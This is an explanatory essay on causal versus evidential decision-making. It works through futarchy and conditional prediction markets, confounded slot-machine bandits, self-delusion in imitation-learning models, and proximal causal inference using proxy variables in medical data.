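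Other defenders argue that the bias should disappear for a bid large enough to change the decision. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the exchange will flip it if its price ends above 50 cents. You might pay 45 cents, because the price is likely to go above 50 only if someone discovers that the coin is better than you thought. But suppose you accidentally bid the price up to 51 cents five minutes before the end. The high price is now no evidence that anyone has discovered anything, so you should sell. On this view, a trader should push an option into first place only if she thinks it is worth the price even when nobody else has discovered anything in its favor.

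The argument works if no new information can arrive between the bid and the decision. Dynomight's second coin example doesn't meet this condition. Each day the exchange has a 1 in 30 chance of ending trading immediately and flipping the higher-priced coin, and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing B's type. The decision and the revelation are equally likely to come first, and traders never know in advance which price will be the last.

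If the decision comes first, a contract on B is worth 59 cents. If the revelation comes first, the contract pays $1 with probability 0.59, and otherwise the trader gets her money back. The price x at which she breaks even satisfies

½ × (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0

which gives about 74 cents. B is therefore well ahead of A at the moment of decision, and the exchange flips the worse coin. The loss is small here, because B is worse by only one percentage point. It becomes larger if B has only a 50% chance of being the good kind. A trader who pushes its price to 61 cents then loses 11 cents on average if the decision comes first, but gains 19.5 cents on average if the revelation does. She has a reason to push B into first place although she knows that A is ten points better. The price settles at about 67 cents.

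Hanson answers this example by turning the uncertain date into a series of separate decisions. Just before each possible decision time, traders would bet on flipping A, flipping B and waiting. A contract on B would count only if the exchange flipped B at once, so it would cost 59 cents. If waiting were free and certain to reveal B's type eventually, it would be worth 83.6 cents, and the exchange would wait. This remedy requires the decision maker to control the timing. A board that might have to act suddenly in a crisis can't promise that no news will arrive after the last useful price.

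The Manifold newsletter accepts the coin result but argues that the flaw is no more fundamental to these markets than gerrymandering is to a republic, because a careful designer can avoid it. It calls the example artificial because traders know the exact odds, someone reveals the truth about one option before the market closes, and the prices choose the coin automatically. Exact odds and automatic choices are unusual, but companies and governments often learn about one option before they have to choose.

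Although Dynomight uses the word "flaw", the blogger wants more conditional markets and would treat them like observational studies, as one piece of evidence to be weighed with care. Dynomight denies that their prices measure the effects of decisions without some extra device, or even reliably rank options correctly.

An argument from January 2026 goes further and says that futarchy can fail even if the market has complete control and no insider knows anything. Imagine a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. National welfare will be 100 in good times or 60 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull would lower it by 5 either way. Suppose traders come to believe that the market approves bulls in good times and rejects them in bad times, and that it does so 80% of the time. Then

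welfare given approval = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 87

welfare given rejection = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68

The bull looks better by 19. Because these prices determine whether the market approves the bull, the belief can help make itself true. On this view, Hanson's precautions don't help, because the traders' own opinions about the economy are the common cause.

A trader with enough money could still break the pattern. If times are good with probability 0.8 when the market approves the bull, rejecting it in the same circumstances would leave welfare at 92. She can buy contracts on rejection, which start at 68, until their price passes 87. Her purchases then cause the market to reject the bull, and she holds contracts worth 92. A small trader can't do this because her bids don't change the decision. Her contracts pay out only when other people reject the bull, which usually happens in bad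 times. The pattern therefore depends on whether any trader can change the decision alone, and whether she could be confident that a late change in the price came from her own bids rather than bad news.

### Making some decisions at random

A decision made by tossing a coin has no common cause with the outcome. Dynomight suggests that a decision maker announce that she will roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, bettors get a refund and she decides however she likes, with the help of the prices. If it lands on 20, she decides by tossing a coin, and the bets count.

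Traders now have to consider only the case of the coin toss. The billionaire is equally likely to be spiteful whichever way the toss goes, so the two contracts are worth 105 − 5 = $100 and 100 − 5 = $95. The $5 gap is the effect of firing the chief executive. Randomising also guarantees overlap, since each option has some chance of being taken whatever the circumstances.

The refunds are essential. If the board decided 5% of cases by coin toss but let the bets count in the other 95% too, the contracts would still be worth about $83 and $99. A similar difficulty affects Hanson's proposal to avoid adopting changes at random and instead randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a futarchy was going to accept. He expects this to give good estimates for rejected changes. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the rejection being random, and the example suggests that they would.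 If all decisions to keep the chief executive count, her contract still costs about $99. If only random reprieves count, the price is $75, because half of them come from cases of spite. This is a fair comparison with the $80 for firings, since half of those also come from spite.

Randomising some decisions avoids Dynomight's theorem because the exchange no longer always refunds everyone when the price is low. Dynomight's example is a blogger who wants to reconsider banned commenters only if the market price implies at least a 25% chance that they will be reinstated. Below 25%, he could still read one appeal in ten, chosen at random, and multiply the stakes by ten when he does. A trader's average gain is then the same whether the price ends above or below 25%, so she has no reason to consider the threshold when she bets.

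A similar correction works for experts who report probabilities. Suppose that someone flips whichever of two coins, A or B, an expert reports as more likely to land heads, and pays her $1 minus the square of her error on that coin. She knows that A lands heads half the time and B one time in ten. If she is honest, A is flipped and she gets 75 cents on average. If she lies and says that A never lands heads, B is flipped, so her lie about A is never tested, and she gets 91 cents on average because B is easier to predict.

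To remove the temptation, give each coin some chance of being flipped and divide her reward by that chance. If r(A) and r(B) are her average rewards for predicting each coin, and p is the probability of flipping A, her total is

p × r(A)/p + (1 − p) × r(B)/(1 − p) = r(A) + r(B)

Her reports may affect p, but p no longer affects what she earns, so she does best by reporting honestly on both coins. The formula fails if either chance is zero. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (2025) notes that Chen and colleagues' formal work on decision markets also requires some randomness, so that the options are explored.

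*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* recommends randomising only one decision in a thousand, and argues that this is enough to make prices reflect only the effects of a decision. It also claims that existing prices already reflect at least some of the causal effect, because people and institutions sometimes ignore markets at random. This is true only if their reasons for ignoring the market are unrelated to the outcome, unlike those of the spiteful billionaire, who also ignores the market and whose behaviour caused the problem.

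Deciding at random sometimes means choosing the worse option. If the board tosses a coin 5% of the time, it keeps a bad chief executive in 2.5% of cases, which loses about 12 cents a share on average. For a government deciding whether to risk a war, even one random decision in a thousand could be unacceptable. A decision maker also can't randomise what other people do. For example, a company that wants to know how it would fare if a rival sued it can't make the rival decide at random whether to sue.

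Hanson has suggested counting bets only if an election is nearly tied, because the winner is then almost random. Dynomight points out that a close result may itself affect what happens next. If one candidate would respond to a narrow defeat by encouraging riots, the market would make her opponent look dangerous, even though a clear win for him would lead to no trouble.

Another drawback is that traders' money sits idle. If bets count one time in a thousand, a $10,000 prize is worth only $10 on average to someone deciding whether to research the question. The organiser could offer $10 million instead, and *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* estimates that an insurer would cover that prize for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters objected that traders would still earn more by lending to the government than by tying up their savings in bets that are nearly always refunded. One solution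 is to open a thousand markets on different questions, let traders use the same money to bet in all of them, and settle one chosen at random.

Rare settlement also makes manipulation cheap. Suppose that officials toss a coin between two contractors 1% of the time, and otherwise give the work to the one with the higher market price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who keeps its own price higher has a 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 probability of getting the work because of that price, while its bets settle only 0.5% of the time. It could therefore risk about 158 times the profit from the contract and still break even on average. An honest trader who bets against it gets paid equally rarely. She might reduce her costs by using as collateral a claim that pays $1 only if the market settles, which should cost about half a cent. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers organisations that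 issue digital tokens. It describes other ways for proposers to raise the market price conditional on approval without adding matching value, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals.

Even with perfect traders, randomising settles the dispute over Newcomb's problem only for people who already want the causal answer, which is to take both boxes. An ordinary conditional market would put the chance that the opaque box is full at 99% if you take one box and 1% if you take both, so going by the prices, you would take one. If bets count only when you choose by a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, the toss reveals nothing about the box. The two prices must then be equal, so you take both boxes whenever you don't toss the coin. The predictor expects this, so both prices fall to about 1%. If she can foresee the toss, the prices return to 99% and 1%, and you take one box.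 A commenter who worked through a version of this case found this route to the causal answer strange and doubted that randomised markets would reach it in every such problem.

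## The gambler whose inclination reveals a hidden cause

Deciding by coin toss, as in a randomised market, removes any common cause of the decision and its outcome. It also discards any information about that cause that the decision maker could have drawn from her own inclination. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino where a gambler wins 30% of the time if she ignores her inclination and can win 45% if she uses it well.

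The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Its researchers have found that they can predict which machine a gambler favours if they know both whether she is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, and gamblers don't realise that either affects them. The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino has set their payouts accordingly.

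| Gambler | Lights | Machine she favours | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | steady | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sober | blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| drunk | steady | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| drunk | blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average chances of winning are

playing as inclined: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15

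playing M1 whatever the inclination: (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

playing against inclination: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45

Always playing M2 also wins 30% of the time, and so does choosing a machine by coin toss. Bareinboim and colleagues report the 15% and the 30% but not the 45%, which follows from their payout table.

### What the records and the trial leave out

In the story, the law requires slot machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor, pay them to play a machine picked at random, and find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. Someone who watches ordinary gamblers finds that both machines pay out 15% of the time. The casino therefore passes its inspection while paying its customers at half the legal rate, and a gambler has no reason to prefer one machine to the other based on either set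 of figures.

The records of ordinary play lack overlap, because nobody in them favours M1 and plays M2. The inspectors' trial includes such people, but the inspectors didn't write down which machine each person would have chosen. The 30% win rate they found for M2 is an average of 45% for people who favour M1 and 15% for people who favour M2.

To find the best policy, a gambler has to keep these two groups apart. Bareinboim and colleagues propose a rule for doing so:

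1. Before acting, note the inclination i.
2. Choose the act a with the highest E[Y(a) | inclination i], the average payout of a among people with that inclination.

On the casino floor, the causal graph is

payout ← drunkenness and lights → inclination → act

with another arrow from the act to the payout. When a gambler who favours M1 considers playing M2, the rule cuts the arrow from inclination to act and leaves the arrow into the inclination alone. Her inclination tells her that she is either sober under steady lights or drunk under blinking ones. She keeps those probabilities for both machines, so M1 is worth 0.15 to her and M2 is worth 0.45. If she instead conditioned on playing M2 in the way ordinary gamblers do, she would be using the probabilities for people who favour M2, and M2 would seem to be worth only 0.15.

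She only has to know which machine she was about to play, not whether she is drunk. Her inclination is a proxy for the hidden conditions, much as the felt desire was for the lesion in Eells's defence of smoking. She keeps using what she learns from it when she considers the other machine, as Ann did with the device's recommendation in the game of chicken.

The rule doesn't favour CDT or EDT. A causal theorist who knows her inclination should condition on it before she considers an intervention, which gives her a payout rate of 45%. An evidential theorist who knows her inclination gets the same rate, as long as her final choice gives no further evidence about the lights or her sobriety. Either can go wrong by ignoring the inclination. Both machines then seem to the causal theorist to pay 30%, and to the evidential theorist to pay 15%, so neither theorist has a reason to prefer one machine.

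### Combining the two sources

With two machines, a gambler can calculate the 45% without trying out the policy. Half the people the inspectors sent to M2 favoured it anyway, and the records show that such people win 15% of the time. Let w be the chance of winning on M2 for the other half, who favoured M1. Then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w

w = (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.45 for people who favour M2 and play M1.

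Statisticians call this kind of comparison the *effect of the treatment on the treated*. It requires knowing how people who played M1 would have done on M2. The trial shows this on average, because it sent some people just like them to M2.

In the casino, the records and the trial are each silent about which machine to play. They can also give firm advice that is wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a second casino with the same gamblers but different payouts, which come to these averages:

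| Inclination | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| M2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In the records, M1 pays out 40% of the time for people who choose it, compared with 15% for M2. In the trial, M2 does better, at 37.5% to 35%. The best policy is again to play against inclination, which wins 45% of the time. The subtraction gives each machine's payout rate for people who favour the other. For people who favour M1, for example, M2 pays out at a rate of (0.375 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.60.

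The subtraction assumes consistency, which here means that people who favour M2 win as often when an inspector sends them there as when they go by themselves. Suppose the casino could recognise the inspectors' recruits and let them win 30% of the time on either machine, but let everyone else win only 15% of the time. The records and the trial results would be the same, and the subtraction would still give 45%, but a gambler who switched machines on her own would win only 15% of the time. The inspectors in the story recruit ordinary players from the floor partly to guard against this kind of trick.

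The records and the trial must also come from the same mix of gamblers and the same payout settings, and those settings must still apply when the gambler plays. A casino that noticed its customers switching would presumably reprogram the machines.

Finally, the gambler has to read her inclination before she acts, and it has to be the kind that the people in the records acted on. She can tolerate much more error than Eells's smoker could. If she misreads her inclination one time in ten, she wins 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 42% of the time, and as long as she is right more often than not, she does better than she would by tossing a coin to choose.

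A gambler who favours M1 and decides to switch is now about to play M2, and the records show that people who play M2 do badly. She still shouldn't switch back, because the records describe people who went with their first leaning. Her decision to switch came from studying the figures, so it gives no new evidence about the lights or her sobriety. The rule fails only if she has thought about the figures for so long that she no longer has a first leaning to consult. She then can't tell which group she belongs to, and a coin toss is as good as any other way of choosing.

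### Learning the rule by playing

In a *bandit problem*, a player chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to learn about them while playing. A common solution is *Thompson sampling*. For each machine, the player keeps a range of plausible payout rates, weighted by how well they fit her results so far. On each turn, she draws one rate at random from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. She therefore tries machines she is uncertain about fairly often at first, and settles on the best one as the ranges narrow.

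Bareinboim and colleagues simulated three versions of this method, each over 1,000 plays, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured *regret*, which is how many fewer wins a player gets than someone who always knows the hidden conditions and picks the better machine.

| Player | Regret in the first casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| ignores her inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
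| keeps separate estimates for each inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| does the same, and starts with the records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first row confirms the 45%. In the first casino, the machine that a gambler doesn't favour is always the better one, so a perfectly informed player wins 450 times in 1,000. A player who can do no better than a coin toss wins 300 times, 150 fewer. In the second casino, a player who always chose M2 would win 75 fewer times than a perfectly informed player, and the simulated player missed a few more wins while learning that M2 was better on average.

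Before *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* appeared at the machine-learning conference NIPS, reviewers questioned how much of this was new. One wrote on the paper's NIPS review page that once a player can observe her inclination, this is "just" a *contextual* bandit problem, in which she sees some relevant fact before each choice. Bareinboim and colleagues largely agreed, saying that treating the inclination as a context was the essence of their proposal. They added that earlier work on bandits hadn't distinguished the act a player intends from the act she performs.

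The same reviewer objected that only the third player in the simulations got to use the records. The second and third rows do compare players with different data, but causal reasoning is what justifies using those data. By consistency, the records of people who chose M1 also show how M1 pays people who favour it, so the third player can enter them under "favours M1, plays M1". She has nothing to enter under "favours M1, plays M2". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the 2015 algorithm learns those payouts entirely by playing and doesn't calculate them from a trial. The simulations therefore support the rule of choosing by inclination, but they don't test the subtraction.

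Another reviewer asked what would happen if the inclination had nothing to do with the payouts. Keeping separate estimates for each inclination would then slow a player down, since she would have to learn the same two payout rates twice. The delay is modest with two machines and two inclinations, but with ten of each she would have to learn 100 rates instead of ten.

### Four machines

Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, also use the trial results. They define an agent's *intent* as the act her circumstances, including hidden ones, would lead her to perform if nothing interrupted her. Their new casino has four machines, here called A to D, and each combination of sobriety and lights leads gamblers to favour a different one.

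| Machine she favours | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 20% of the time, while in a randomised trial every machine pays out 40% of the time. A gambler who knew the table would win 60% of the time by playing the machine after the one she is inclined to play.

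Subtraction no longer finds this policy. For machine B, the trial and the records imply that gamblers who favour one of the other machines win on B about 47% of the time:

(0.40 − 0.25 × 0.20) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47

But this is an average of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, and the data don't show which figure belongs to which group. To find out, a player has to stop when she is about to act, note which machine she intended to play, and try different machines at random. Forney and colleagues prove that randomising in this way measures the effect of the treatment on the treated for any number of acts. Statisticians had thought it could be measured only in special cases, such as a choice between two acts.

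The older data can still speed up her learning. The three unknown payouts for B must add up to 1.40, so if she has learned that B pays 0.50 to people who favour D and 0.30 to people who favour C, she can infer that it pays 0.60 to people who favour A. Forney and colleagues combine inferences like this with the player's own results, and give less weight to the noisier estimates. They also compare different machines for people with the same intent. This comparison would give the same answer as the subtraction if the figures were exact, so it can help only by evening out errors in the estimates.

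In their simulations of 3,000 plays, a player who used all three kinds of data had an average regret of 42 wins, compared with 65 for one who used only the records and her own results. Playing at random would have led to a regret of about 600. Noticing one's intent therefore matters far more here than combining the data cleverly. The evidence all comes from simulated gamblers whose intent the program reads perfectly, so it doesn't show how well real people could report theirs.

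Real experts have inclinations that reflect things they can't put into words. A doctor's gut feeling about a drug may depend on signs of a patient's wealth or health that aren't recorded in the file. If an automated system replaces the doctor and learns only from the file, it loses that information. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and give a method for planning when the system is limited in how often it may ask a human what they intend to do. In the first casino, asking about the gambler's inclination raises the chance of winning that play by 15 percentage points. An adviser who could ask on half of all plays would win 37.5% of the time.

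### When a model learns from its own acts

The gambler's inclination is evidence because the hidden conditions produced it. But a computer model that imitates people can mistakenly treat its own act as evidence about a condition that did not influence that act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to predict what comes next in recordings of the expert, but is not told where the prize is.

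When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then draws the same inference from its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is one-half.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own acts as interventions while still conditioning on what it observes. Write θ for the hidden condition, a for the act and o for what the model sees afterwards. Up to rescaling, the two ways of updating are

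P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops the middle factor, which represents how the expert's acts depend on what she knows. Pushing the barometer's needle removed a factor for the same reason.

A slot-machine example shows how much damage that factor can do. The best of five arms pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts with no information about which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and loses.

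| Probability that arm 3 is best | Own act treated as evidence | Own act treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| after the pull | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| after the loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The model that treats its act as evidence is more confident in arm 3 after losing on it than it was at the start. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds, always with arm 1 as the best. In one run, the model that treated its acts as evidence pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five rounds. In another, it settled on arm 2. The model that treated its acts as interventions explored more, and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

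Ortega and colleagues considered models trained only to predict text or behaviour. In their example, a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer keeps correcting it, but it goes back to cheeseburgers whenever he asks again, as if its own sentence had come from someone who had seen the menu. The researchers expected this error to be negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and serious when those observations are scarce or ambiguous.

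They proposed removing the error in training by letting the model act and then showing it what the expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert who is available to answer. They considered the problem open when only recordings of the expert are available. Once the model does something the recorded expert didn't do, the recording no longer shows what would have followed, and collecting more recordings doesn't help.

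According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), when a learner gathers its data by acting, the conditional probabilities it estimates are also causal ones, whereas the two can differ when it learns from other people's experience. In the casino, however, a causally correct estimate was not enough. The player who ignored her inclination learned from her own plays and correctly estimated 30% for each machine, but this was an average over two groups that she needed to tell apart.

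*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) clarified when imitation goes wrong by varying how predictable the expert and the environment were. A model that conditioned on its own actions failed when the expert was fairly consistent and the environment noisy, because it inferred the hidden condition mostly from its own past actions. A model that treated its actions as interventions did about as well as the expert. The five arms fit this pattern. For a model that conditions on its own actions, pulling an arm counts six to one in favour of that arm being the best, and a loss counts only three to one against. If the best arm paid 90% of the time and the others 10%, a loss would count nine to one against, which would outweigh the pull, and the model would learn from its losses.

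Training a model on the results of its own behaviour also helps. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that learned to open a padlock from recordings of experts who knew the code and always entered it correctly the first time. Further training on its own attempts reduced the error, presumably because some of those attempts were wrong, so entering a code was no longer a sign that the code was correct. Ortega and colleagues had warned that a language model retrained on its own text would only confirm its mistakes. Both claims can be true if the padlock attempts record whether the lock opened, while the language model's text is added to other writing with no such correction.

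Methods for imitating better-informed experts long required either a simulator or an expert who could answer questions during training. Many also assumed that the expert fully knew the hidden condition and that this condition stayed fixed throughout a task. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this work to hidden conditions that the expert knows only in part and that change during the task.

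## Measured proxies for a hidden cause

The gambler's inclination was a proxy for the hidden conditions behind it. A doctor who learns from old records can't ask about anyone's inclination, but the records may contain other proxies. Suppose she is deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Earlier doctors tended to give it to sturdy patients, who were also more likely to recover without it. Nobody measured frailty, so she can't compare patients who were equally frail. The causal graph is

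drug ← frailty → recovery

with another arrow from the drug to recovery.

*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) shows how two proxies can reveal the drug's average effect. One proxy, Z, must be linked to recovery only through frailty and the treatment. The other, W, must be linked to the treatment and to Z only through frailty.

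In these records, Z could be a quick health score that the prescribing doctor saw, with 1 for good health. W could be a grip test that a nurse gave earlier for an unrelated study, with 1 for a pass. The score influenced who got the drug but doesn't affect recovery, and the prescribing doctor never saw the grip result. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, give a real example of Z from HIV treatment. Doctors used to consider a patient's immune cell count when deciding whether to start treatment. The count is an error-prone snapshot of the immune system's real condition, which is what affects how the disease progresses.

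### Solving for the drug's effect

Suppose the records contain four groups of equal size.

| Treatment | Health score | Passed the grip test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | good (Z = 1) | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| drug | poor (Z = 0) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| no drug | good (Z = 1) | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| no drug | poor (Z = 0) | 0.26 | 0.16 |

On average, 0.75 of the patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 0.25 of the others, so the drug seems to raise the chance of recovery by 0.50. To correct this figure, the doctor looks for two numbers, h(1) for patients who passed the grip test and h(0) for patients who failed it. Their average has to match the recovery rate in both groups that got the drug:

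0.74 × h(1) + 0.26 × h(0) = 0.84

0.56 × h(1) + 0.44 × h(0) = 0.66

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that h(1) is larger than h(0) by 1, so h(1) = 1.10 and h(0) = 0.10. Half of all patients passed the test, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug is

0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.60

For patients who didn't get the drug, the same steps give h(1) = 0.90 and h(0) = −0.10, with an average of 0.40. The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by 0.20, less than half the difference in the raw records.

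The method works by extending a line. Among patients who got the drug, those with good scores recovered more often. The score doesn't affect recovery, so they must have been sturdier, and their higher pass rate on the grip test reflects this. As the pass rate rises from 0.56 to 0.74, recovery rises from 0.66 to 0.84. In the whole population the pass rate is 0.50, and extending the line down to that point gives a recovery rate of 0.60. When every variable has two values, the formula in Miao and colleagues does this in one step, giving the two observed rates weights of −1/3 and 4/3:

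−1/3 × 0.84 + 4/3 × 0.66 = 0.60

The values h(1) = 1.10 and h(0) = 0.10 are the two ends of the line, where everyone passes the grip test or nobody does. They can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because they aren't the recovery rates of any real group. Suppose 80% of sturdy patients and 20% of frail ones pass the test. Averaging h over sturdy patients gives 0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.90, and averaging it over frail ones gives 0.30, which are their actual recovery rates on the drug. Because the grip test is unreliable, h(1) and h(0) have to be further apart than these two rates.

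The doctor doesn't need to know how unreliable the test is. If 90% of sturdy patients and 10% of frail ones passed, and all sturdy patients and 20% of frail ones recovered on the drug, the table would look the same and the answer would still be 0.60. An earlier method, by Manabu Kuroki and Judea Pearl, generally required estimating the error rates of W first, which in turn required W to have no effect of its own on the outcome.

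Statisticians call h a *bridge function*. In general, for a treatment a, it has to satisfy the first of these equations, and the second then gives the average potential outcome:

E(Y | a, z) = Σ h(a, w) × P(w | a, z)

E(Y(a)) = Σ h(a, w) × P(w)

Here E stands for an average, and the sums run over the values of W. If the records also contain measured common causes, such as age, the doctor solves the first equation separately for each of their values and averages the results.

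### Adjusting for the grip test alone

We could instead compare patients with the same grip result, which may seem simpler. Suppose, as before, that 80% of sturdy patients and 20% of frail ones pass the test, and that grip itself has no effect on recovery. Among patients who got the drug, 85% of those who passed and 56% of those who failed recovered. The equally weighted average of these two rates is about 0.71. The same average without the drug is 0.29, so the drug seems to raise the recovery rate by about 0.41.

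This is still about twice the true effect, because patients with the same grip result aren't equally frail. Among patients who passed, 92% of those who got the drug are sturdy, compared with 57% of those who didn't. Also adjusting for the health score gives a slightly worse estimate, 0.42. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues warn that a regression that includes W, or both W and Z, generally remains biased. Their method for linear models predicts W from the treatment, the measured covariates and Z, then adjusts for the predicted value instead of W itself.

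Doctors can't avoid the problem by measuring the real cause, because most medical measurements are proxies. The blog post *Barren proxies* points out that the glucose in a drop of blood on a test strip never returns to the body, so the reading can't affect the patient's health directly. The size of the problem depends on how reliable the measurement is. If the grip test misclassified one patient in a hundred instead of one in five, adjusting for it alone would give an effect of 0.22.

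Even one unreliable proxy can reveal confounding. In the records, 65% of patients who got the drug had passed the grip test, compared with 35% of the others. The drug can't have affected an earlier test, so the two groups must have differed already. Epidemiologists call a variable used this way a *negative control*. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) describes how this check developed into the two-proxy method.

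Correcting the bias with only one proxy requires further assumptions. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, one established method assumes that the treatment changes every person's outcome by the same amount. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) studies a model in which the proxy is independent of both the treatment and the outcome once the hidden cause is known. In the method with two proxies, W doesn't have to be independent of the outcome once the hidden cause is known.

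### How the conditions can fail

A proxy that itself affects the outcome can bias the estimated effect without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose that patients with a good health score also get physiotherapy, which raises their chance of recovery by five percentage points with or without the drug. The drug's true effect is still 0.20, but the equations count the extra recoveries as an effect of sturdiness, and the estimate falls to 0.12.

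W can fail in a similar way. If the nurse gives the grip test after treatment has started, and the drug raises everyone's chance of passing by six points, the estimated effect falls to 0.14. Giving the test earlier prevents this, but W would still be invalid if the prescribing doctor took the result into account. We can't tell from the records whether either proxy meets its condition, because both conditions concern what happens among equally frail patients, and nobody measured frailty.

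The proxies also have to be informative enough for the equations to have a useful solution. If the health score carried no information about frailty among patients who got the drug, both equations would become

0.65 × h(1) + 0.35 × h(0) = 0.75

The values 1.10 and 0.10 satisfy this equation and give a recovery rate of 0.60. Setting both values to 0.75 also satisfies it but gives a rate of 0.75, so the data no longer determine the recovery rate. If the grip test were no better than a coin toss, there would be no solution, because the average of h(1) and h(0) would have to equal both 0.84 and 0.66.

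A weak proxy can be nearly as bad. Suppose the health score is so loosely related to frailty that, among patients who got the drug, the pass rates are 0.66 and 0.64 and the recovery rates are 0.76 and 0.74. With exact figures, the answer is still 0.60. But if chance moves the recovery rates by one percentage point each, to 0.77 and 0.73, the answer falls to 0.45. In the original example, an error of the same size would lower the answer only to 0.58.

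Researchers can check for weakness by seeing whether Z and W are correlated within each treatment group. They can't check as easily whether the proxies distinguish enough levels of the hidden cause. Z and W each need at least as many categories as frailty has, so two yes-or-no proxies generally can't correct for three levels of frailty. If frailty varies continuously, the proxies have to reflect every way it varies, a condition called *completeness*. The equation for h then becomes an integral equation, and small errors in the data can produce large errors in its solution.

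With too few categories, we may still be able to test whether the drug has any effect. If it had none at any level of frailty, one line would pass through all four groups in the table. Instead, the two groups that got the drug lie on a line 0.20 above the line for the other two. Miao and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test that can work even if Z has fewer categories than the hidden cause. For example, a three-level W and a two-level Z can be enough for three levels of frailty.

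The remaining conditions in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) are consistency, overlap, and the requirement that the hidden cause and the measured covariates together account for all the confounding. Overlap must hold at every level of frailty. If no frail patient got the drug, every patient who did would be sturdy, so Z would carry no information about frailty in that group and the equations for the drug would have no unique solution.

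### Estimates from real patients

*Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used paired proxies to estimate what would have happened in an HIV prevention trial if some participants had received a placebo. The trial compared injections of the drug cabotegravir with a daily pill. Within a year, 0.41% of the injection group and 1.22% of the pill group became infected. The trial had no placebo group because withholding a treatment known to work is hard to justify.

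In another trial, of an antibody, about 3% of the 898 people analysed in the placebo group became infected within a year. But people in the two trials may have faced different local risks, depending on how common HIV was where they lived and on their sexual networks. Neither trial measured these risks. Song and colleagues used region (Latin America or elsewhere) as Z. For W, they used rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia at the start, which 15% of people in the cabotegravir trial and 9% in the placebo group had. The treatment variable was the trial a person joined.

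| Method | Estimated infections within a year on placebo |
|---|---|
| adjusting for age, gender and race | 3.0% |
| also adjusting for both proxies | 2.9% |
| five versions of the proxy method | 4.3% to 5.5% |

Adding the proxies to the ordinary adjustment made almost no difference, as with the grip test. Cabotegravir prevented an estimated 90–93% of infections by the proxy method, compared with 86% by ordinary adjustment. The "placebo" comparison includes some protection from the daily pill, because tests found traces of its drugs for 39% of the follow-up time in the antibody trial.

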